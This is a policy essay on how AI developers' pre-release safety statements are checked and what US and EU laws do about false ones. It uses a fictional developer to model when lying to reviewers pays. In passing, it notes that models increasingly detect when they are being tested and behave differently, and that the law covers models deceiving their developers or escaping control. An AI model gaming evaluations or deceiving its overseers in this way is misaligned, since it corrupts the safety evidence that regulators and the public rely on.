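# AI safety statements checked before release but not sanctioned afterwards

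## What is checked before an AI model is released, and what could follow if it proves false

Before releasing a new model, an AI company usually publishes an account of what the model can do, how the company tested it and what precautions were taken. Customers, researchers and regulators rely on that account because few of them can examine the model as closely as the people who built it. Several laws now require companies to provide one. A safety statement is any claim about the model's risks, its tests or the developer's own precautions, whether it appears in that account, a company policy or a government filing.

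Pre-release review is any check of AI safety statements before the model comes out, whether by the developer, an outside evaluator or an authority. A later sanction is a legal consequence the developer faces after release for a false statement or a broken promise. Developers who expect review but no sanction may have less reason to tell the reviewer or the public what they know, including what is unfavourable. This worry is plausible but not obviously right, and parts of it are out of date, because by December 2026 several laws at least formally penalized false safety statements.

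### The documents and who reads them

The oldest of these documents is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had been discovered only after companies put the systems to use. The proposed card has nine headings, from intended uses and test data to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two as examples, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. They intended the card partly for people affected by a model, who might use it "to pursue remedies" after something went wrong. But the scheme was voluntary, and companies were told they need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

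Many developers now publish a system card, which covers the whole product (the model and its filters, tools and rules of use). The technical reports accompanying these cards can exceed 50 pages. Here, "model card" refers to both model cards and system cards.

Much of what a card contains comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and, in safety work, what it could help malicious users do, such as carry out a cyberattack. Some use fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests.

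A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and it applies to successive models. It usually centres on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. A framework is therefore partly a description, which may be inaccurate, and partly a promise, which the developer may break.

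California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state law SB 53, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" by the day it deploys a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card that includes this information counts as the report.

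The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires more detail. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and update the report if something later undermines the justification.

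Very few outsiders read any of this before release, so the developer mostly checks itself. Its own staff read the material, as do outside evaluators if the developer has engaged them. The AI Office gets its report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days late, so its officials may start reading after customers have started using the model. The European public may see nothing, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out when the Code appeared. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

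### From good practice to legal duty

For several years all of this was done by custom. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a study by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that many developers had begun to publish cards voluntarily and that the cards varied greatly in breadth and depth.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) also committed them not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach if they explained the change publicly. More organisations joined later, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks.

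Legislators then built on what the companies were already doing. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Code remains voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

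### One invented release

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, is preparing a model. In January its staff test whether the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The test has 100 questions, and Larkfield's safety framework requires strict limits on access if the model scores 50 or more. The model scores 31. On 1 March Larkfield releases it with a model card that gives the score and the conclusion that the model offers novices no meaningful help. Larkfield also promises in its framework to repeat the test after any major upgrade. In September a university team gives the model the same 100 questions, and it scores 62.

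The September test is a look-back check, which compares what a developer stated before release with what someone observed afterwards. It shows that the card and the model no longer match. The reason is harder to determine, because at least four different histories would produce the same result.

Larkfield's statement may have been false when it was made. Suppose staff ran the test twice in January, once on the model alone and once with web search switched on, and the second run scored 58. If Larkfield then wrote in the card that the model had stayed below 50 in every test, its own records contradicted that statement.

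The estimate could also have been honest but wrong. In that case, Larkfield ran the test once, using the best method its staff knew, and the university team found a better way to draw out the model's knowledge over the summer. There is reason to expect many such cases. Bengio and colleagues report that current evaluations do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

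An omission is harder to spot. In this history, the run with web search took place and the model scored 58, but Larkfield wrote in the card only that it scored 31 without web search. Every sentence in the card is true, but a reader can't see what is missing or tell whether the developer hid it or never had it. NTIA gave a real example. Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, with percentages, but for LLaMA 2 it disclosed little more than that the data was a new mix from public sources. NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to distinguish obfuscation from unknowns. Some omissions are legitimate. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

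Finally, Larkfield may have broken a promise. The card was accurate in March, but in June the company gave the model web search, a major upgrade on any reading, and skipped the retest. Such a breach can be hard to establish, because it depends on how firmly the developer committed itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether the companies had kept them. A promise to retest "as appropriate" would have committed Larkfield to very little.

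These distinctions decide who is liable. A false-statement ban makes a materially false or misleading safety statement unlawful even if no harm follows. "Material" means important enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude or decide. A hidden 58 is material because it crosses Larkfield's own threshold, but a misprint of 31 as 32 is not. California has such a ban for statements about catastrophic risk. Its good-faith exception, which spares a wrong statement that was sincere and reasonable when made, would protect the honest estimate. Liability for the omission would depend on whether it counts as "misleading". Liability for the skipped retest would require a separate duty to follow one's own framework, which California also imposes on large developers. To tell the four histories apart, an investigator would need Larkfield's test logs and internal messages, which the university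 team doesn't have.

### Three forms of the gap

"Developers face no consequences" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which.

"Not sanctioned" can mean that no sanction exists. The Seoul commitments are the clearest case, since they contain no penalty and appoint nobody to judge compliance. A company that ignored them would face only public criticism, unless a general law against deception covered its statements.

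"Not sanctioned" can also mean that a sanction exists but is narrow or capped. A law may cover only the largest developers or only catastrophic risks, or it may set a maximum fine that is small compared with what a release earns. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hacking incident involving OpenAI. That example is an incident rather than a false statement, but a statement can fall outside a law in the same way.

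In other cases, a sanction exists but nobody uses it. Sometimes this is because enforcement powers start later than the duties they enforce. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A rule can also go unenforced because the authority lacks staff, expertise or access to the developer's records.

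The remedy for a missing rule is legislation, for a narrow rule amendment, and for an unenforced rule investigators and money. All three problems may look much the same to a developer deciding what to put in a card, because in each case a false statement is unlikely to bring much of a penalty. Which problem applies depends on the law and the statement. The same company can face a real penalty for a false claim about bioweapons risk and none for a false claim about, say, how often its model gives bad medical advice.

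### Why so much rests on candor

In many fields, a reviewer can buy a product and test it. This works only partly for AI models, because the developer designs the tests, runs them and chooses which results to report, usually before any outsider sees the model.

At each step, a developer can get a flattering result without reporting a false number. A red team's findings can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and whether the model has access to tools, according to Bengio and colleagues. Outsiders can't readily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Even a modest claim may be impossible to check. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what a checker would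 need for each main type of claim. Checking a claim that compares a finished model with its base version requires, among other things, the reward model (the program that scored answers during training) and the evaluation pipeline, and developers almost never release either.

The EU's Code requires random samples of transcripts, which partly address selective reporting because a developer cannot show only its best ones. The samples don't help with tests the developer never ran. Each company also sets its own level of acceptable risk under the Code, though it must do so in advance.

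Safety disclosures can fall short without any intent to mislead. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of how such documentation works in practice. They found that the people writing it often lack the time, resources and incentives to do it well. They also warn against confusing documentation with transparency, since a company can keep excellent internal records and publish a poor selection from them. A model card with little detail may result from a legal strategy or from an overworked team, and the threat of a fine would affect the two quite differently.

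### Four rival answers

On one view, checking safety statements before release but not penalising false ones afterwards makes developers less candid. An unfavourable finding leads to delay, lost customers or expensive safeguards, while a false reassurance brings no later penalty. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. Candour can suffer without anyone lying outright, if developers consistently choose the more comfortable of two defensible ways to run or report a test.

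Many lawyers would predict the reverse, that liability makes developers less candid. If any frank sentence in a card can be used as evidence in court, the company's lawyers will cut such sentences, and the public will get shorter, vaguer cards. People with this view tend to favour a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defined class of statements or conduct from liability, so that developers can report bad news without fear.

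Others think existing law is enough. AI companies have always been subject to contract, tort and criminal law, and the general rules against deceiving consumers and investors apply to them too. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had misled the public (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit shows that an authority thinks it already has the legal powers it needs, though its allegations are not a court's findings.

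The last answer is that the main obstacle is measurement. If nobody can measure a model's dangers well, most wrong statements will be honest estimates, it will be hard to prove otherwise in court, and penalties will fall on unlucky developers as often as on dishonest ones. In that case, better tests would do more than any fine to make model cards accurate.

More than one of these answers could be right, since a modest penalty might improve candor and a ruinous one destroy it, and both could matter less than the state of the science. But the answers predict different things. When liability rises, companies should disclose more bad news if the gap erodes candor, and less if liability chills it. Researchers can test this in company law through natural experiments, which estimate the effect of a legal change that applies to some firms and not others. Whether existing law suffices depends on what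 happens when someone invokes it. If measurement is the real limit, about as many models should turn out safer than stated as more dangerous. Errors that consistently favored the developer would be hard to explain by poor instruments alone.

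## What current laws do about a false safety statement

Reading the laws is the quickest way to test the claim that existing law is enough. Their wording sets the maximum penalty for a developer that misstates a model's risks, but not how likely that penalty is. This section starts with California because it tried two quite different designs and because New York and Illinois then copied much of its text.

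### The perjury clause California dropped

California's first attempt was the 2024 bill SB 1047. An early draft, available from the bill tracker LegiPlex, would have required developers to send the state an annual certificate of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer under penalty of perjury. Another version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, combined a perjury certificate with annual outside audits from 2028. Perjury can carry a prison sentence, so a false certificate would have put the executive who signed it at risk as well as the company.

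Perjury in California means stating as true something material that one knows to be false, so an honest error in a safety estimate doesn't qualify. Opponents of California's AI safety bill misread the law when they said developers could go to jail for getting an estimate wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* recounts that the startup investor Y Combinator promoted a version of this claim.

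The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the clause anyway in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at a group that supported the bill, described the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The certificates became "statements of compliance" addressed to the attorney general. The bill no longer created a new crime, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that the new statements would carry less legal weight.

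The bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model with $200 million of training compute, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. But Calvin notes that after the August amendments, the state could have collected civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under that provision, a developer would have paid nothing for a false statement that endangered nobody. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

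### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has the opposite design. Its penalties are small, but they don't depend on harm.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception to the ban on false or misleading statements for those that were sincere and reasonable. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million a year.

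The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not cover models below that threshold, however capable they are. The main duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Claims about bad medical advice or a chatbot's effect on teenagers will usually fall outside this definition.

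Under California's section 22757.12, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. This makes the voluntary promises in the framework legally binding. The invented developer Larkfield promised to repeat its virus test after a major upgrade and then skipped it. Larkfield would be in breach even if every sentence it published was true.

But Larkfield also writes the promise. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Larkfield could therefore delete the retest promise in June and not explain why until July. A cautious lawyer would advise promising little, in general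 terms. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish only basic facts in its release report, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and need not mention risk. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. The section does not define how detailed these summaries must be, and a summary can omit a great deal. But a report that left out a result crossing a risk threshold might not count as a summary of the results. The state could then bring a case over a defective document even if no individual sentence was misleading.

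The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published reports, so it appears to cover blog posts, interviews and answers to outside evaluators.

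That breadth may have a drawback. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, one reader thought the ban would encourage companies to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. Another answered that the required summaries make complete silence impossible. Both have a point, because the duty to speak covers fewer occasions than the ban does. For example, a company can't skip its release report, but its chief executive can decline to discuss bioweapons on a podcast.

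To qualify for the good-faith exception, a statement must be both sincere and reasonable. If Larkfield's staff sincerely believed the score of 31 but had run the test with obviously broken software, the exception wouldn't cover their statement. This standard is closer to ordinary carelessness than to fraud, which normally requires an intent to deceive.

A commenter on the explainer guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement fell outside the exception. That depends partly on who has the burden of proof, which the section doesn't specify. Courts often expect the party relying on an exception to show that it applies. If they do here, Larkfield would have to produce the test logs that explain its confidence. Otherwise, the attorney general's investigators would have to find them.

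Developers that redact a document do not have to explain the redaction if doing so would reveal the secret. They must keep the original for five years, which preserves evidence for a later case, but this section of the law does not expressly give the attorney general a right to see it on request. The amended SB 1047 would have given the attorney general that right.

A separate provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced on Public.Law), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general might reach a higher total by counting each false statement separately, but the provision doesn't define a violation.

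SB 53's civil penalty also applies only to large developers, although the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer. A company with $400 million in revenue and a very capable model can break the ban without risking the penalty. This is odd for a law about what models can do, since a new company may build a dangerous model well before it earns much money.

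Developers have fewer duties after release. The section does not expressly require them to correct a release report that was reasonable when published but later proves wrong. When the university team gets a score of 62 in September, Larkfield can apparently leave the March card unchanged. If Larkfield repeats the old claim after learning of the new score, it will struggle to argue that doing so was reasonable. A court would have to decide whether leaving the page online counts as repeating the claim.

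A substantially modified model needs a new report, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Frontier developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The university's discovery probably isn't such an incident, because three of the four categories require actual harm and the fourth covers models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

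### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version forbade developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to a summary in the National Law Review. An amendment later cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

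The amendment also changed what the state must prove. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word. It removes the word "knowingly," so a careless statement can now be unlawful. It also removes the explicit mention of omissions, so the state must argue that an omission made a statement misleading. Overall, the amendment made many violations easier to prove and greatly reduced the penalties for all of them. Which change matters more depends on whether most bad statements are lies or careless errors.

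New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. Developers must describe "in detail" in their framework how they handle each subject, which gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague one. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the scheme and can write further rules, so it could require fuller reports without new legislation.

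New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts. If the statement contains false information, the office can charge the company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. This daily penalty does not apply to a company's safety claims, such as those about bioweapons.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same ban, exception and daily charge, and New York's caps on penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework duty until 2028 but sets no later date for the ban. Illinois therefore bans false statements about catastrophic risk a year before it requires anyone to have a safety framework.

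From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the whole section, including the ban on false statements, and can see unredacted versions of what the developer published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

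An audit could narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what the state can prove. An auditor who found Larkfield's January run with web search could compare it with the card and report a material deviation from the law. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and the penalty section applies only to developers, so Illinois would have to pursue a dishonest auditor under other law. The amended SB 1047 would have let California seek penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations.

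The New York and Illinois Acts both expressly rule out a private right to sue. California's SB 53 has no such express bar, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although it too allows only the attorney general to seek the civil penalty. It also lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The lack of an express bar could matter because California's unfair competition law can treat a breach of another statute as a separate violation. A customer who lost money because of a false safety claim might try to sue over a breach of SB 53 this way, though it is far from certain that a court would allow it.

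### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines than the three American states, but its penalties for misleading information apply mainly to what companies tell officials and certification bodies. In the three states, it is unlawful to mislead anybody about catastrophic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break the rules that apply to them. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or supplies information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading".

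The word "incomplete" is important because officials wouldn't need to argue about whether a true sentence had misled anyone. If the AI Office requested every result from January and Larkfield sent only the 31, the missing 58 would be enough for a fine, provided Larkfield had at least been negligent. An honest, careful mistake would not be fined, and much the same is true in California.

Article 101 doesn't make clear whether its penalty for misleading information covers only replies to a formal request or also what a company sends unprompted, such as the Model Report under the Code of Practice. Article 99, which deals mainly with other AI systems, is more precise. Its fifth paragraph sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading information given to national authorities or certification bodies "in reply to a request" (*Article 99*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute's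 *Chapter XII*, which marks the 2026 amendments, shows that they kept this offence. Article 101 omits the words "in reply to a request", which supports the wider reading, but it puts the penalty in the same clause as failure to answer a request, which supports the narrower one.

The public gets less protection, because neither article generally bans misleading people about a model's safety. A misleadingly positive blog post would matter under these provisions only if it also broke some other duty in the Act.

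The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and rules on how it evaluates models and conducts fine proceedings followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission can request documents, examine a model itself and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Withdrawal could be a worse threat than the fine for a company whose income depends on one leading model.

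In July, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarified the Office's powers of inspection. A developer that sells a model and a chatbot built on it will therefore mostly answer to one authority for both.

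European duties also last longer. Providers must keep their technical documentation current, and those with the most capable models must continue to assess risks and report serious incidents. Larkfield would have to deal with the September result itself.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defect, without having to prove fault. The directive sets no ceiling on the total compensation. Businesses can't use it to recover their own losses.

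A false model card does not by itself give anyone a legal claim, but it can make a claim easier to win, because courts consider how a manufacturer presented a product when they decide how much safety people were entitled to expect. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product defective if the company refuses. Such an order could reveal Larkfield's internal score of 58. Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. AI companies will probably invoke it often because tests for dangerous capabilities are so unreliable.

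### Washington's voluntary scheme and the general law

The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare noted in October that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what participants must state or what happens if they mislead the testers.

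Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, an older law, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It can cover what developers tell federal officials, even in a voluntary conversation and without an oath. Individuals face up to five years in prison. For a developer that takes part in the federal scheme, this creates something like the personal risk that California removed from SB 1047.

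The crime is narrow, though. Prosecutors have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, so it doesn't cover people who were careless or had deceived themselves. The statement must also be made in a federal matter, and model cards on public websites and reports to state offices usually aren't.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a consumer protection law, prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. To enforce it, the Federal Trade Commission must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's choices, but it does not need to prove an intent to deceive. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so a developer that had tested nothing would risk breaking the law by advertising its model as proven safe.

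The FTC has long applied this law to broken privacy promises, which resemble broken promises in a safety framework. It generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind, so a first case mostly serves to expose the company to penalties if it violates the resulting order. Penalties can be large but slow to come, as they were for Facebook. The company settled charges in 2011 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the 2011 order.

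State consumer laws can lead to penalties sooner. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count many violations in a single case. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. That is roughly 300 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Private individuals can also sue if they lost money or property because of the deception, but they can't collect the civil penalties.

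### Whether existing law is enough

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) starts from the premise that fraud and consumer law already punish false statements about AI. That premise supports a broader case for relying on general law, which covers medical advice and child safety as well as catastrophes. General law also applies to small developers, can produce far larger penalties, and in some cases lets victims sue. Investors have separate claims under securities law. The New York and Illinois Acts both preserve duties and remedies under other laws.

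The argument is correct about outright lies to customers. If Larkfield sold its model with a card claiming that no test had exceeded 50, and its staff knew about the 58, the authorities would have a case under consumer law even without SB 53.

Deception law is much weaker when a company says nothing. It can punish a half-truth, such as a model card that reports the 31 in a way that implies there was no worse result, but it does not usually require a company to test for bioweapons risk or publish anything about it. Under general law alone, a company therefore faces the least legal risk if it publishes a short model card. The AI statutes require large developers to say something about catastrophic risk, which gives a court or a rival expert a claim to check.

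Developers can also avoid liability by using vague wording. Courts tend to dismiss general assurances about safety or responsibility as puffery, meaning statements that no reasonable person would rely on. Pao and colleagues describe a ruling in a suit by investors in General Motors, whose subsidiary Cruise ran driverless cars. The court let claims over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy" proceed because an engineering standard defines it, but not claims over "fully driverless". AI has few such standards, so a developer can often choose words that nobody can test. The new statutes help only partly, since they leave developers to define their own thresholds.

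Consumer law also fits safety statements poorly because some of the people they affect, such as outside evaluators, state officials and the people a bioweapon would kill, aren't buying anything. A private plaintiff in California has to show a loss of money or property, and someone who paid $20 for a chatbot may struggle to argue that a false virus score caused one. SB 53 avoids these problems because its ban applies regardless of who read the statement or what they bought.

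The general law covers a wider range of lies than the AI statutes do, but the AI statutes also cover some failures to disclose and some broken promises. Neither does much about an estimate that was honest in March but that everyone knows is wrong by September. Only the EU has a clear continuing duty to keep the record current, and the public there may never see the corrected version.

| Law | What developers must state before release | Is a false statement unlawful in itself? | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Who can bring a case | Duties after release |
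|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release report; large developers add a framework and risk summaries | Yes, on catastrophic risk or framework compliance | Exempt if sincere and reasonable | $1m per violation, large developers only | Attorney general | Follow framework; report incidents; no express duty to correct |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As California, with a detailed framework | As California | As California | $1m, then $3m per violation, large developers only | Attorney general | As California |
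| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As California; framework from 2028 | As California | As California | As New York | Attorney general | As California, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Technical documentation; Model Report for Code signatories | Yes, to the Commission, at least in reply to a request | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission | Keep documents current; most capable models: assess risks, report incidents |
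| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Depends on the system | Yes, in reply to a request | None specified | 1% of turnover or €7.5m, whichever is higher | National authorities | Depends on the system |
| EU Product Liability Directive, after 9 December 2026 | Nothing | No; a defect must cause harm | No fault needed | Compensation, no ceiling | Injured people | Liability can extend to updates |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Nothing | Yes, if it deceives consumers | No intent needed | Usually an order first; fines for breaking it | FTC | Obey any order |
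| California consumer law | Nothing | Yes, if it misleads the public | No intent needed | $2,500 per violation | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Obey any injunction |
| US criminal code, section 1001 | Nothing | Yes, in a federal matter | Knowing and wilful | Five years in prison, plus fines | Federal prosecutors | None |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Early access for the government, if the developer takes part | Not public; section 1001 applies | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

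## Theory: when a false statement to a reviewer pays

Whether the maximum fines in these laws deter a false statement depends on how much a developer gains from the statement and how likely the developer is to get away with it. We can use a small model to compare these for Larkfield, in the version where its staff know about the score of 58.

Larkfield can report the 58, or it can write that every test stayed below 50. An honest report delays the release while the company adds the safeguards its framework requires, and the delay costs it an amount G. If Larkfield lies, the reviewer catches it with probability d. It then faces the same delay plus an extra cost C, for a second and more suspicious review. A lie that passes saves Larkfield the G, but with probability p somebody exposes it after release, and the company pays a fine F and loses an amount R through damage to its reputation. Compared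 with honesty, lying pays when

(1 − d)(G − p(F + R)) > dC

The left side is the expected profit from a lie that passes, and the right side is the expected cost of one that doesn't.

### How large the fine would have to be

Suppose G is $100 million and C is $10 million. The reviewer catches half of all lies, outsiders later expose a fifth of those that pass, and reputation doesn't matter. These figures are invented. With a fine of $1 million, the left side is 0.5 × (100 − 0.2) = 49.9 and the right side is 5, both in millions of dollars, so Larkfield gains $44.9 million by lying. The fine would have to reach $450 million for lying to stop being profitable.

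The table gives the fine needed, in millions of dollars, for other chances of detection.

| Chance that review catches the lie | Later exposure 5% | Later exposure 20% | Later exposure 50% | Later exposure certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 450 | 180 | 90 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 300 | 120 | 60 |
| 90% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 91% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

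A review that catches half of all lies barely reduces the fine needed compared with no review. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% cuts the fine by five sixths, and above about 91% no later fine is needed. Such rates may be achievable even though tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, because catching a lie is easier than measuring a danger. A reviewer with Larkfield's test logs would find the 58 in an afternoon, while one who saw only the model card would have to discover the capability from scratch. So d depends heavily on what the reviewer is allowed to see.

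California's $1 million cap is tiny on this scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune, so the company takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Even if exposure were certain, a $1 million fine would only lower the detection rate needed at review from 90.9% to 90.8%. California's attorney general would have to establish some 450 separate violations to reach the fine in the main example. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's revenue. That would be enough if Larkfield expected at least a 6% chance of exposure followed by the full fine, though the Commission can impose less than the maximum.

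A reputational loss deters as much as a fine of the same size. With the fine capped at 1, Larkfield would need to expect a reputational loss of 449 to be deterred. It would suffer that loss only if somebody discovered the false statement and told its customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this with AI companies that choose whether to pay for safety, users who choose whether to adopt the product, and journalists who tell users what the companies did. In this model, reporting can make safety profitable, but only if it is accurate enough and users can get it cheaply. Journalists would find it difficult to report accurately on a false claim about a test that nobody outside the company can repeat.

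Penalties at the review stage deter lying more per dollar than later fines. In the main example, a lie has a 50% chance of incurring the review penalty C but only a 10% chance of incurring the later fine F, because it must first pass review and then be discovered. A dollar added to C therefore deters five times as much as a dollar added to F. If C were 100, Larkfield would gain nothing by lying, even with no later fine.

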